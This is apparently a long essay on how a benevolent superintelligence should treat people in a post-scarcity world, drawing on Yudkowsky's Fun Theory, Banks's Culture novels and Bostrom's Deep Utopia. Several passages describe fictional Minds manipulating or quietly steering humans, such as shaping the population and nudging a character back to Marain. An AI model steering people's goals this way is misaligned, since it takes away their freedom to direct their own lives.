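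A superintelligence could similarly improve the rules by which the world works, keep them stable and simple enough for people to use, and otherwise leave individual lives alone. Yudkowsky compares such rules to gravity. People learn how gravity works and build their aeroplanes accordingly, instead of praying to it for an exception. They do pray to gods, and would pray much more to a god who answered. He presents improving the rules as a minimum standard that any other way of helping should match.

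Another reader wanted the same thing from the welfare state. He would much rather receive a fixed weekly sum under published conditions than have an official decide how much he deserved or how much would be good for him. Someone replied by suggesting an unconditional income for everyone, which is the flat gift in the table.

One reader objected to fixed rules because a consistent legal system endlessly repeats its mistakes, which nobody should call justice. The objection is stronger against a superintelligence than against a judge. A judge who makes an exception may be biased or wrong, but a superintelligence might know that breaking the rule once would spare somebody a ruined life. Yudkowsky proposes that it follow the rules anyway. The reason must be that once it makes exceptions, people will start planning around its mercy rather than around the rules.

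In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he personally imagines that a good superintelligence would set up a world with better rules and fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were". It would vanish when people no longer needed it. He says his most painful memories are of other people thinking they knew better and acting on his behalf.

He also rules out programming this picture into an AI. He wanted a superintelligence to follow what humanity would want on reflection, as far as people's wishes agreed, rather than its programmers' tastes. So the background rules are only his guess about what people would choose, and his method would produce a helpful god instead if most people preferred one.

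### Can simple rules protect people?

Yudkowsky admits that modern law fails his test, because nobody can know all of it. In the comments, he proposes that one person should be able to read the complete law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Another commenter mentions an old custom, possibly Icelandic, of reciting the whole law aloud before each session of the legislature, which would keep the law even shorter.

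Other readers thought this was unrealistic. One claimed that the best possible tax code would take about a page, with a list of rates and a few deductions. Critics asked how that page would define income, and pointed out that a single popular tax credit takes several pages to describe. Courts and regulators have to fill in any details the written law leaves out. Another reader concluded that a law can be precise or easy for ordinary people to understand, but not both.

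Careful drafting alone would not solve the problem. A reader who liked the proposal listed harms he would prevent in the present world, including asteroids, illness, accidental death and unwanted suffering. A machine can deflect every asteroid without knowing anything about the people below, but "unwanted" suffering is much harder to prevent. Marathon runners and mourners suffer, and many of them wouldn't want to be stopped. The machine would have to judge what each person wants, moment by moment, which would make it very close to the meddling god that the rules were meant to replace.

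A commenter raised this objection in general terms, arguing that the improvements people want involve complicated things like harm and consent, so the rules might need intelligence to handle them. People could then end up in a world run by an alien mind, though a friendlier one than they had feared. The commenter thought it might be better for the rules to act somewhat like a person, since humans are good at reasoning about people.

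Yudkowsky replied that rules only need to be simple *for humans*. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, but people find it easier to predict because they can imagine being the judge. Someone else added that people need to understand the rule, but not the process that produces it. This partly answers the objection, because a superintelligence could apply the word "unwanted" just as a sensible neighbour would, and people could plan around that. But people argue with judges, flatter them and ask for mercy, which they can't do with gravity. The rules for physical dangers can probably work like laws of nature, but rules about consent will still work more like courts.

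### Do the rules themselves steer everyone?

Another reader said he would lose all motivation to work if he knew that someone had made the rules easier. He wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI dreams up". (FAI, or Friendly AI, is Yudkowsky's term for a well-meaning AI.) But people already make all their choices within a scheme, which includes gravity, ageing and death. Yudkowsky says that if a god would rule a world with better rules, then a malevolent god must rule the present world, where everybody ages and dies. However, somebody would have chosen the new scheme, unlike the present one.

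The economist Robin Hanson argued that anyone who builds an AI to carry out what humanity would want on reflection is still imposing their own preference, however abstract and generous, and that many people would regard this as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that by this reasoning George Washington was a tyrant who happened to want democracy, and choosing not to control people would count as controlling them. A commenter answered that Washington had used force against farmers who resisted a tax. Hanson is right that someone has to write the rules and that some people will object whoever does, but the rules can still leave people more freedom or less, as Yudkowsky's reply implies.

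Counting the choices in a rulebook is one way to estimate how much freedom it leaves. A rulebook that takes a month to read, at fifteen hours a day, has about seven million words. Even if each word represented ten yes-or-no choices by the author, a generous estimate, the book would contain about 70 million choices, which is less than one for every hundred of the world's more than eight billion people. A superintelligence that foresaw the results of every possible rulebook of that length still couldn't pick one that settled how each life would go, because there are far too few to choose from.

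Short, general rules prevent the AI from aiming at a result for one particular person, as it does with the woman in the top-up example. But whoever writes the rules still has enormous influence over what kinds of lives are common, because a single sentence about inheritance or alcohol could change the average life a great deal.

The last step of Yudkowsky's picture, in which the superintelligence vanishes, is also harder than it sounds. Unlike gravity, a rule that nobody gets cancer would need something to keep enforcing it. The superintelligence could leave only if people became much more capable and could take over that work.

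### Living by one's own strength

Yudkowsky wants people to become more capable in any case. His essay "Living By Your Own Strength", of 22 December 2008, begins with hunter-gatherers who strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and carved their own flutes. People now depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. According to *Seq Rerun Living By Your Own Strength*, he accepts that present civilization needs this specialization, but he doesn't think the trend has to continue. A society with power to spare could give up some efficiency, and people could spend their lives acquiring new strengths.

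One reader doubted that our ancestors were so self-sufficient, since they divided work among men, women, children and slaves. Another asked whether anyone would prefer making tools to buying them from an expert and getting on with life. The second objection shows that self-reliance has to be selective. Our furniture maker might enjoy forging one chisel, but if she had to make all her tools, she would have little time to make chairs. An outside helper can't easily decide which strengths she should acquire, because that depends on what she wants to do with them.

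### The Culture and its Minds

The Culture is the best-known fictional society in which people don't live by their own strength. It is the setting of a series of novels that the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks began in 1987. Its thirty trillion citizens have no money, no disease and no need to work. They can switch off pain and release drugs from their own glands. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the large ships and habitats. The novels still influence people who build AI. Boucher and McAvan (2026) report in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have all named Banks as preferred reading.

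Yudkowsky admires Banks's Culture and calls Banks "the one to beat" among utopian writers. But *Amputation of Destiny* argues that the Culture leaves humans without a role. If they want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it rather than telling them to work it out for themselves. They play complicated games that have no lasting consequences. They don't seem to get smarter with age, and most choose to die after about four hundred years. Yudkowsky suspects the two are connected.

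He compares the Minds to Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help Aslan defeat the White Witch, but Aslan gathers the army, leads it and wins. The children are "just along for the ride", and the plot would make more sense if they had defeated her themselves.

Yudkowsky considers the Minds' presence a problem even apart from their manipulation of people, which is common in the novels. He asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom with or without Minds nearby. An imaginary opponent protests that nobody could have the Culture's wealth without the Minds. He replies that this makes them a drawback worth accepting rather than a benefit. Some of his readers did want the Minds. One said that they would add diversity, and that he was never going to be the main character anyway.

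The need for a role appears in the novels too. *Consider Phlebas* says that the only desire the Culture can't satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless". So its Contact organization seeks out less fortunate civilizations and tries to improve them. Yudkowsky doesn't think this can justify the citizens' lives. A Mind could do any of their jobs better and faster, and eventually there would be no one left to rescue. If the only point of life were to end suffering, there would be no reason to go on living once suffering had ended.

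He proposes either keeping superior minds away from ordinary human affairs or giving human-level people different emotions. He prefers the first option for people who already exist. They would get smarter at a pace that suited them and decide later what sort of galaxy to create. A superintelligence would still exist, but he wants its builders to ensure that it isn't conscious at first, partly so that it doesn't become a new and greater main character. Later generations might start life as Minds, or with a temperament that doesn't mind being outclassed.

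### The first person who wants to grow fastest

A reader named Zubon objected that if people could grow at their own pace, somebody among six billion would want to become a Mind immediately. That person could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, and the Minds would be back within a week. The superintelligence could forbid anybody to get far ahead, but Zubon thought it an odd moral position to restrict one person's intelligence because another isn't ready for it.

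Yudkowsky treats this as a coordination problem. If some people can grow as fast as they like, others have to grow faster than they want to keep up. He suggests either separating the fast growers from everyone else or slowing their experience of time.

Suppose Ann wants to double her abilities every year and Ben every ten years. After ten years, Ann would have multiplied hers by 1,024 and Ben by two. But if Ann's mind ran at a tenth of the normal speed, she would live through only one year in that time and double once, so she and Ben would stay level. Each would still grow at the pace they wanted, as measured by their own experience.

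The method is ingenious, but it separates Ann from Ben. She can hardly have a conversation with him, because he seems to her to talk ten times too fast, and she misses most of what happens in his life. One reader argued that everybody would want to run as fast as possible, because someone who skips a thousand years has lost them. Another pointed out that people would have a reason to alter their own preferred rate of growth, and that society would split into groups that couldn't easily meet. Holding everyone to the same rising standard would avoid that split, but then hardly anyone could stand out.

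A fence keeps Ann's experience intact and lets her become a Mind somewhere else. This fits Yudkowsky's view, since he thinks the universe is big enough to contain far greater minds already, and they don't trouble him. But the fence has to hold against people who keep getting smarter. Some superintelligence would have to stay ahead of them to guard it, so that superintelligence could never vanish.

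### Banks's defence of the Culture

Banks (1994), in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, agrees that people hate to feel useless. His answer is to make work indistinguishable from play. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, with as much human supervision as people want to provide. Yudkowsky rejects this kind of arrangement because the job exists for the sake of the person doing it.

Banks gave a better answer in a 2010 email interview, which Roberts (2014) published after his death. People in the Culture make art because they enjoy it and find it fulfilling, not to prove how brilliant they are, since they know almost any Mind could do it better. So the Minds take away only one motive for making art, the wish to be the best. A reader recalled that in *Look to Windward* a famous composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as good as his. It says that it could, but that this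 takes nothing away from his achievement.

This works well for composers, who can enjoy writing music whether or not anyone needs it, but less well for people who want to protect a city or decide its future. Yudkowsky's criticism is strongest for those activities because their point is the result, and a conscientious person should step aside if a Mind would produce a better one.

Banks also insists that nothing in the Culture is compulsory. Anyone can call a referendum, and every citizen has one vote. People can choose biological immortality, have their personalities copied into AIs, or leave for another civilization. So humans could become more like Minds, though the novels mostly describe people who don't want to. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who thinks they obviously should. But Banks also writes that humans on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites",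 and that even the more arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to them.

The Culture has hardly any laws, so it protects people in nearly the opposite way to Yudkowsky's background rules. A small robot called a slap-drone follows a murderer for life to make sure they don't kill again. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* highlights a further punishment, "social death", in which the murderer stops getting invitations to parties. This system relies on the good judgement of Minds and neighbours in each case, which makes it more flexible than a rulebook, but a citizen can't easily check whether anybody is steering them.

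Several readers defended the Minds on safety grounds. Human societies have always produced people who want to seize power, and one reader argued that a civilization of humans needs something like the Minds to stop them. Another said that the Culture would have lost its great war if humans had made the decisions. He said that if his life depended on beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov, he would let a chess program choose the moves. This is a good argument for letting Minds handle emergencies, but not for letting them manage ordinary life.

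### How much should a well-meaning AI do?

The blog post *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (September 2025) revived the argument about the Culture by deliberately reading the books against their author's intentions. The Culture has trillions of citizens from several species, yet their values are strangely similar. Hardly anyone has a huge family or starts a dangerous cult, though they have the means to do both. The post concludes that the Minds must have shaped the population, probably through its genes, and that humans there are closer to pets than to independent agents.

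Some of this is weak as evidence, because a novelist can make trillions of people agreeable by not writing about the others. Banks openly sided with the Culture, but he also said that its language, Marain, was an attempt at a universal language that encouraged people to think clearly and humanely, and so was not culturally neutral. The New Atlantis calls it "a subtle but immensely powerful training" in correct ideology. In the discussion of *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, a reader recalled that when the hero of *The Player of Games* stops speaking Marain among aliens, a drone notices the change in him and gets him to use it again.

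Marain shows a gap in the proposal for background rules. A language passes all of Yudkowsky's tests because it is stable, the same for everyone and easy enough for a child to learn. Yet it can influence what people want, whereas gravity only limits what they can do. A designer who wants people to steer their own lives would also need to test whether a rule tends to change people's goals as well as their means.

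Another reply described the opposite extreme, from John C. Wright's *Golden Age* novels. The superintelligences in these books prevent violence, protect property and otherwise leave people alone on principle. Nobody may stop people from wireheading themselves compulsively, deleting their capacity for pity or fixing their values forever. One character starves after spending everything he has on maintaining the delusion that he is someone else. Citizens can protect themselves by signing a contract in advance that lets others restrain them. This compromise is clever because the person chooses the steering, but the people who most need such a contract are the least likely to sign one.

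*De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes restraint as a design principle. It warns that an AI with the right values could still let one set of values dominate the whole future, so it recommends against giving AI systems goals that expand without limit. In the money example, an AI told to make every life as good as possible always has a reason to give somebody more, while an AI with a limited task can finish it and stop.

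The most practical suggestion in the 2025 discussion is to start with a superintelligence that commits itself to do nothing in human affairs except stop other superintelligences, then increase its help until the mixture of safety, comfort and independence is as good as possible. The reader who proposed this didn't think the starting point was ideal, since people would still get cancer. Starting this way means people have to justify each new kind of help, whereas in the Culture they would have to justify refusing it. But even the minimal version would steer individual lives to some extent, because if people can grow, it will eventually have to decide when Ann has changed from a person it must leave alone into a superintelligence it must stop.

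## Deciding which failures, dangers and temptations to leave in

A superintelligence that follows stable rules still needs a rule for what happens when people fail. Suppose the furniture maker has kept her interesting work and nobody steers her customers. She may lose to a friend at chess, or spend a year on a set of chairs that nobody likes. She may burn her hand on the glue pot, lose a finger to the saw, or die in a workshop fire. Machines could prevent all of these, so the designer has to decide which to allow.

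| What can go wrong | What keeping it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A lost game | The contest, since nobody can really win a game that nobody can lose | A bad evening |
| A lost project | The link between how well people work and what they end up with | Months or years of effort |
| Pain in proportion to the mistake | A warning that people can't ignore, and some use for courage | Suffering, even for people who gain nothing from it |
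| Lasting injury | The seriousness of dangerous skills | Years of disability after a moment's inattention |
| Death | The full reality of danger, for people who seek it out | The rest of a life, and other people's grief |

Few people would want to abolish lost games, because games would then amount to little more than a "YOU WIN" screen. Failed projects are nearly as easy to defend, because if every set of chairs found a delighted buyer, the maker's skill would make no difference. Further down the table, the harms grow much faster than the benefits. They also fall on people who never wanted the challenge, such as the neighbours when a workshop burns.

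Good medicine would blur the line between pain and injury. If doctors could regrow a finger in a month, losing one would be like a very bad burn. But a superintelligence could presumably regrow it in an afternoon, so someone would have to decide to make patients wait the month. A furniture maker who lost a finger might see that wait as punishment for carelessness. Setting the same wait for everyone would at least make it less personal.

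### How much a mistake should hurt

Yudkowsky came to the question of pain through books on writing, which taught him that stories are about people's pain and that every scene must end in disaster. In *Serious Stories*, he uses that advice to try out the argument that a good life must contain some pain, because a world where nothing goes wrong contains no stories worth reading, and nobody would want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about.

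Yudkowsky doesn't accept the argument as it stands, because the best story and the best life are different. Most people don't face assassins, and their lives don't seem emptier for it. One of his readers loved visiting fictional worlds full of danger but wanted to spend his own life quietly doing accounts. Still, Yudkowsky finds stories in which everything goes right almost unbearable to read, and he wonders whether such a life would grate in the same way. He suggests that stories may need striving but not pain. If that is also true of lives, a designer could keep lost games and lost projects and drop everything below them in the table.

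He also has a less flattering explanation for why the great stories are tragedies. People feel pain much more easily than pleasure. *31 Laws of Fun* says that an unskilled torturer can do more harm in thirty seconds than a very skilled lover can do good in thirty minutes. Perhaps writers use misery because happiness isn't intense enough to reach a reader. If so, the great tragedies wouldn't be evidence that life needs pain, because their power would come from a fault in how people are built.

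The more radical way to correct the imbalance is to abolish pain. Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto first published online in 1995, sets out a strategy for ending suffering in all sentient life. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Pearce argues that pain and low mood evolved because they helped our ancestors' genes to spread, and that this is no reason to keep them. He wants to use genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) to replace them with "gradients of bliss". People would still feel better at some times than at others, and would act on the difference, but even their worst moments would be pleasant.

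Suppose a person's feelings run from −100 to 100, and touching a hot stove takes her from 0 to −50. If engineers add 200 to the whole scale, the stove takes her from 200 to 150. The drop is the same, so she has the same reason to pull her hand away. An ideal decision-maker would behave the same way on either scale, because only the differences between outcomes affect its choices.

That raises the worry that 150 would become the new agony. Yudkowsky guesses it wouldn't, because human brains have separate circuits for reward and punishment. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and he has never heard that a shortage of pleasure becomes intolerable to them. But they have to check themselves constantly for cuts and burns, so any replacement for pain would have to warn people as reliably as pain does.

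His readers suggested intermediate designs. One wanted to remove only pain's ability to hold our attention, since people can learn to sleep through the noise of a ship's engine room but can't ignore a stubbed toe. Another described pain asymbolia, a condition that follows some brain injuries, in which people can say where a pain is and how strong it is but don't mind it. A third replied that a child who doesn't mind pain is badly handicapped, and mentioned a girl who was mostly blind from self-inflicted injuries. That objection is serious today, but it would be weaker in a world where machines could watch for burns and regrow fingers.

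Yudkowsky himself prefers what he calls "the path of courage". The designer would remove the kind of pain that destroys people, make people harder to break, and leave other kinds of pain in place. Somebody who touched a hot stove would still get a blister, but nobody would look away for two seconds and spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair. People would still have broken legs and broken hearts. He thinks these would frighten people less if daily life didn't already use up so much of their strength.

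He prefers this path mainly because he is wary of deleting large parts of human nature, but he distrusts his motives. He suspects the path may just feel like the smaller change, and he thinks it would be ironic to choose courage out of fear of a painless world. Children who grew up without cancer or slavery might see no reason to keep heartbreak, and might eliminate it too. He ends by saying he doesn't know whether there is any point in delaying that last step.

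Pearce and Yudkowsky both want to eliminate torture, starvation and disease, which account for most of the suffering anyone would want to prevent. They disagree about whether to keep blisters and heartbreak. The case for keeping them depends on the sufferer being able to make something worthwhile of them. A gazelle in a lion's jaws can't do that, so the argument gives no reason to leave animals in pain. For people, both plans start by removing the worst suffering. A designer could do that first and decide about the rest later, especially since people who had edited out heartbreak might never want it back.

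Pearce's plan would also apply to the mildest failures in the table. Losing a chess game hurts a little, and on his scale it would have to feel slightly less blissful than winning. That difference might be enough to make people try. Failure can have real consequences without pain, although a reader of *Serious Stories* insisted that real accomplishment needs real consequences and that real consequences need pain. The furniture maker who wastes a year on bad chairs has lost the year however she feels about it.

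### The corridor and the mountain

Failure may also seem less real if there is always an easy way to avoid it. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky imagines a computer game with a long, difficult route to the goal and a side corridor that bypasses every enemy. The corridor also provides all the items and experience that the player could have earned the hard way. The player refuses to use it but can always see it. Yudkowsky thinks this would spoil the game, because the player would know, each time they shot an alien, that there had been an easier path. He also imagines a devil who makes somebody miserable solely by offering wishes that the victim never accepts.

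In a solved world, every challenge has a corridor beside it. The furniture maker could always ask a machine for the chair.

Bostrom thinks people can deal with this by building the restriction into the goal. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he gives the example of golf. Golfers want to get the ball into eighteen holes using only a golf club, so carrying it there by hand wouldn't achieve what they want. According to Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom's examples of such goals include climbing Everest, which people find meaningful even though nobody needs to do it.

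In his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people in utopia could ask a machine to teleport them to the summit of Everest, but climbers today could already hire a helicopter, and everybody knows that this would be cheating. Nobody actually sells helicopter trips to the summit, although a pilot first landed there in 2005. Snowdon, the highest mountain in Wales, is a better example, because crowds of people still walk up even though a railway has run to the top since 1896.

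The railway differs from Yudkowsky's corridor in two ways that might explain why walkers don't mind it. A passenger who reaches the top of Snowdon hasn't climbed it, whereas a player who takes the corridor gets the same items and experience as one who fought. Walkers also decide only once, at the bottom, while the player has to decide at every fight.

Readers gave some evidence from real games. One played Skyrim, which lets players change the difficulty at any time, on its harder settings. He found this more satisfying overall, but felt tempted to turn the difficulty down after every hard battle. Another complained that players of Deus Ex: Human Revolution could bypass almost every obstacle through the ventilation system, and that this undermined an otherwise well-designed game. These are two people's impressions, and the first supports Bostrom about as much as Yudkowsky, because the player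 resisted the temptation and enjoyed himself.

An experiment could help to decide between them. Researchers would assign players at random to one of four versions of the same game:

- no corridor
- a corridor that is always visible and gives full rewards
- a corridor that is always visible but gives no rewards
- a corridor that players can choose only at the start, after which it closes

They would then compare how much everybody in each group enjoyed the game, not just the players who refused the corridor, who might be unusually determined. If only the second version were less fun, Bostrom would be right that suitable rules can make a shortcut harmless. A designer would then need to ensure that shortcuts didn't earn the same credit and weren't always available. If the third and fourth versions were also less fun, just knowing about a shortcut would do harm, and the designer might have to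 remove it. A few hours of play couldn't show whether people get used to the corridor over many years.

### Too many choices and too many cookies

Yudkowsky also used psychological research to argue that extra options can do harm. In theory, an ideal reasoner can ignore a bad option without loss, but an imperfect one has to spend effort comparing options. He pointed out that one line of code could play perfect chess if the winning move were the only legal one.

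Much of his case comes from work that the psychologist Barry Schwartz popularized in *The Paradox of Choice*. Somebody who picks one dessert out of fourteen gives up thirteen others, rather than the one they would give up if there were only two. Since people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, the longer menu may leave them less satisfied. Within a year, a reader reported that research cited by Tyler Cowen had found no significant effect.

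Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd published the main test of this claim in 2010. They pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero, though results varied widely between experiments. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants to find out why. They concluded that choice overload occurs under some conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want.

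The other finding was that resisting temptation uses up mental energy, which psychologists call ego depletion. Yudkowsky recalled an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests. He was probably thinking of a 1998 study by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, in which hungry students had to eat radishes and leave the cookies alone. These students gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for students who had eaten the cookies and 21 for those who had seen no food.

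In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of ego depletion and found a fairly large average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. But journals tend to publish successes, so Hagger and others organized a new test, with a plan fixed in advance, of 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories. They found an effect of 0.04. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06, and neither new result was distinguishable from zero.

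A designer therefore has little reason to ration desserts, or to worry that each refused cookie will make people think less well. But choice overload could be a problem for someone choosing between new emotions or new kinds of brain, because the options would be very hard to compare and the person might have no settled preferences. The corridor argument doesn't depend on either finding. The laboratory tasks also lasted only minutes, so they are weak evidence about a temptation that lasts for centuries.

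### Locks on ruinous options

Even a temptation that never wears people down can be dangerous if a single lapse is permanent, and the danger grows the longer people live. Suppose a drug or a virtual world is so pleasant that nobody who tries it ever stops, and a person has a one-in-a-million chance of giving in on any given day. The total risk is about 3 percent over 80 years, 31 percent over 1,000 years and 97 percent over 10,000 years.

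Yudkowsky uses the term "devil's offers" for temptations like those in Wright's *Golden Age* novels, where the means to ruin one's own mind are always on sale. He objects that people in that society have to be strong at every moment of their lives, and that even those who could manage it might not want to. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he warns utopian writers against the comforting thought that people can always just say no.

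He thinks people should be able to grow into dangerous powers, so he doesn't want to ban them outright. He proposes that the more dangerous an option is, the less help people should get in reaching it. Somebody who wanted to rewire their own pleasure centres would have to build the instruments themselves instead of buying the operation, and for the most dangerous changes they would have to discover the science too. By the time they were able to make the change, they would hopefully know better. Gravity already works somewhat like this, since people can get into space only if they study hard and build a rocket. The world would be much more dangerous if a six-year-old could get there with string and cardboard.

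Readers doubted that skill is good evidence of wisdom. One pointed out that learning how to change a brain is easier than learning how to repair a bad change. These locks would also be hard to maintain, because the first person to work out the science could explain it to everybody else. Yudkowsky suggested that an authority powerful enough to run the world might be justified in forbidding standard textbooks in some fields. One reader predicted that his future selves would "scream bloody murder", and such a ban would place a heavy burden on everyone to protect a few.

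Most of the protection may come from the years of study rather than from the knowledge. If so, a waiting period would protect people just as well without withholding any textbooks. In the example above, suppose the person had to ask for the drug twice, a month apart. If lapses on different days were independent, the risk over 10,000 years would fall from 97 percent to about four in a million. But a despairing month contains many bad days, so the lapses wouldn't be independent, and the wait would have to be longer than the mood lasts. Another reader suggested copying the way Windows handles a new screen resolution, which reverts after a few seconds unless the user confirms it. A trial that reverses itself would work for many edits to the mind, as long as the edit didn't itself cause the person to confirm it.

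Locks also help with the corridor. A shortcut that took the furniture maker twenty years of study to open would be another challenge, so it could hardly make her work feel pointless.

### Zones where nobody comes to the rescue

Some people will want to risk their lives, and they may feel that a climb doesn't count if a machine will carry them home after a fall. In his *Book Review*, Alexander says that Bostrom briefly suggests utopia-free zones for them, where the superintelligence won't help or rescue anyone and death is permanent. Alexander liked this idea more than anything else in the book.

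Alexander imagines a climber who enters such a zone freely and falls into a crevasse. As she lies dying, she shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. He suggests that she might agree on a safe word beforehand, and asks whether zones without one should be legal. At least five rules are possible, and they leave her with very different risks.

| Rule | What happens in the crevasse | What she risks by climbing |
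|---|---|---|
| Machines rescue everyone who falls | She wakes up in her own bed | The climb |
| Machines rescue anyone who asks | She lives if she can still speak | The climb, and death if she can't ask in time |
| Machines rescue only on a safe word | She lives if she remembers the word and uses it | The same, plus forgetting it or holding out too long |
| Only other climbers may rescue her | She lives if they reach her in time | Death, though skill and companions make it less likely |
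| Nobody may rescue her | She dies unless she climbs out | Death |

Under the first rule, the mountain is a game that she can lose. The second rule restores a little danger, but she would have to be careful about what she shouted in a bad moment. A safe word solves that problem, since she can curse and beg freely and stop only when she means it. Like Yudkowsky's corridor, it gives her a way out at every step. But it doesn't take her to the summit, so using it is more like dropping out of a race than cheating, and it may spoil the climb less than he feared.

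If a climber can summon rescue only with a safe word, a machine must always be listening for it. A superintelligence that listens for the word would also hear every other plea, and if she forgot the word, it would have to listen to her die. Keeping the machines far away would be less cruel than having them refuse to help. If no machine capable of helping were within three days' travel, her life would depend on her own skill and on whoever was roped to her. Somebody would still have arranged the danger, which is the general objection to designed challenge, but the danger would be just as real.

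The case for zones without any rescue is that only they give people the whole risk, and adults can already sail alone across oceans. But a climber who enters such a zone binds a later self who badly wants to live. Wrongly leaving her to die is also a worse mistake than wrongly saving her, because if the machines save her she can attempt the climb again.

She also has more to lose than climbers do now. Suppose the mountain kills one climber in a hundred, roughly Everest's record. A climber with 40 years left loses about five months of life on average by attempting it. Somebody who could otherwise expect another 10,000 years loses a century.

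A safe word therefore seems the right default, and zones without one should be the hardest to enter. A person might have to apply several times over some years, with full knowledge of how earlier visitors died. These restrictions wouldn't make the zones less dangerous for anyone who got in.

Alexander also imagines zones that alter visitors' minds. People might have their knowledge erased and their intelligence reduced, or live as Napoleon for a century in a simulation, with only the vaguest memory of being anybody else. This Napoleon would fear death in battle and then wake up safe in utopia, so he would feel a risk he wasn't running, which is the reverse of what the climber wanted. He also wouldn't remember a safe word, so he would have to specify beforehand how much misery should end the simulation.

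Consent is hardest to arrange in a zone where people settle. Alexander wonders whether utopia might have its own Amish, who do heavy farm work and go hungry if the corn doesn't grow. The adults could agree to that, but their children, who couldn't, would go hungry for the sake of their parents' sense of purpose. If machines fed the children when the crop failed, the parents would know that their families' food didn't depend on the harvest.

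## Finding purposes when no human work is needed

A farmer in Alexander's imagined Amish village works because the family eats what it grows. Few other people in a solved world would have such a reason to work. Even if a designer leaves people hard tasks, stops the superintelligence from steering them and lets them fail, their success may not matter to anyone else.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is mostly about this problem. He wrote it as a week of lectures by an older version of himself. Students interrupt him, and a dean stops the last lecture before the lecturer can reveal the meaning of life. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom said the book doesn't defend a thesis, and that he hopes it will prepare whoever eventually has to decide what sort of future to have. But it does contain an argument, which starts with how much people would lose.

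### Why the loss goes beyond jobs

Losing paid work is the easier part of the problem. In his review of Bostrom, Peter McCluskey highlights the point that retired people and children don't have jobs, and nobody thinks of them as failures. If everyone had an income from capital and land, people could live well without wages. Bostrom thinks they would need a leisure culture, with schools and customs that teach people to enjoy art, nature, sport, food and conversation. Matthew Hammerton, who also reviewed Bostrom, finds this part persuasive, partly because Bostrom describes historical societies with similar cultures.

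Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". By "deep redundancy" he means that machines would also do better at the things people do for themselves. A retired office worker might learn Italian and take up running to stay healthy. In a solved world, an AI could edit Italian into her brain, and tiny robots could condition her body while she slept. She might still enjoy studying and running, but Bostrom thinks that many activities people believe they value for their own sake would lose their appeal without a practical result.

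Learning would probably require human effort for longest. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom describes what it would take to add Italian directly to someone's brain. A machine would have to read billions or trillions of connections between brain cells and work out what they already encode. It would then have to find and make all the changes needed to add Italian without damaging anything else or altering the person's personality too much. Until a mature superintelligence can do that, anyone who wants to know Italian will have to study.

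Child-rearing is the most painful case. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis describes Bostrom's discussion of "D.I.Y. parenting". If an AI nanny would be better for a child in every way, parents who insist on doing the job themselves cause the child some harm, whereas a runner who refuses help from robots risks only her own health.

In the interview with Bi, Bostrom answers that a child already has a relationship with a particular parent. If a perfect robot copy replaced the parent and nobody noticed, something would still have gone wrong, because a different being would now be in the parent's place. This seems right, but it applies only to the relationship, not to every task of parenting. A machine could change the nappies and teach fractions while the parent read the bedtime story.

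Bostrom compares practical needs to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts in shape. People get up, brush their teeth and earn the rent because they have to, and without such needs they might turn into "contented pleasure blobs". It is hard to know whether they would, because nobody has ever lived without practical needs. Even the idle rich whom Keynes despised had to look after their health and bring up their heirs.

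A few jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. Bostrom's examples are priests, prostitutes and politicians. But most people couldn't find work just because they wanted more money. A billionaire with a 200-metre yacht may badly want a longer one, but he can't earn it by working if machines do everything better and more cheaply.

### Five answers, starting with pleasure

The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. Alexander's *Book Review* treats his answers as replies to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Each ring adds something for people who would find simpler pleasures unsatisfying.

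| Bostrom's name | Example | Who would still object |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic valence (how good an experience feels) | Permanent bliss, produced directly in the brain | Someone who thinks bliss should be about something |
| Experience texture (what the experience contains) | Reading Shakespeare with a mind that misses nothing | Someone who wants to do things as well as admire them |
| Autotelic activity (done for its own sake) | Dancing in the kitchen | Someone who needs a goal |
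| Artificial purpose | Climbing Everest without help | Someone who wants the goal to matter to another person |
| Sociocultural entanglement (ties to people and traditions) | Making a friend's present by hand | Someone who wants to meet an urgent need |

Bostrom takes raw pleasure more seriously than most philosophers do. He told Clearer Thinking that it might be the most important single thing in utopia, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they tried it. Alexander thinks wireheading disgusts people because the nearest things to it today are drugs and pornography. Done properly, it might let someone walk through the woods at sunrise feeling both the joy of a first child's birth and Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. Engineers could also add a sense of meaning, since some people already say a drug trip was the most meaningful experience of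 their lives.

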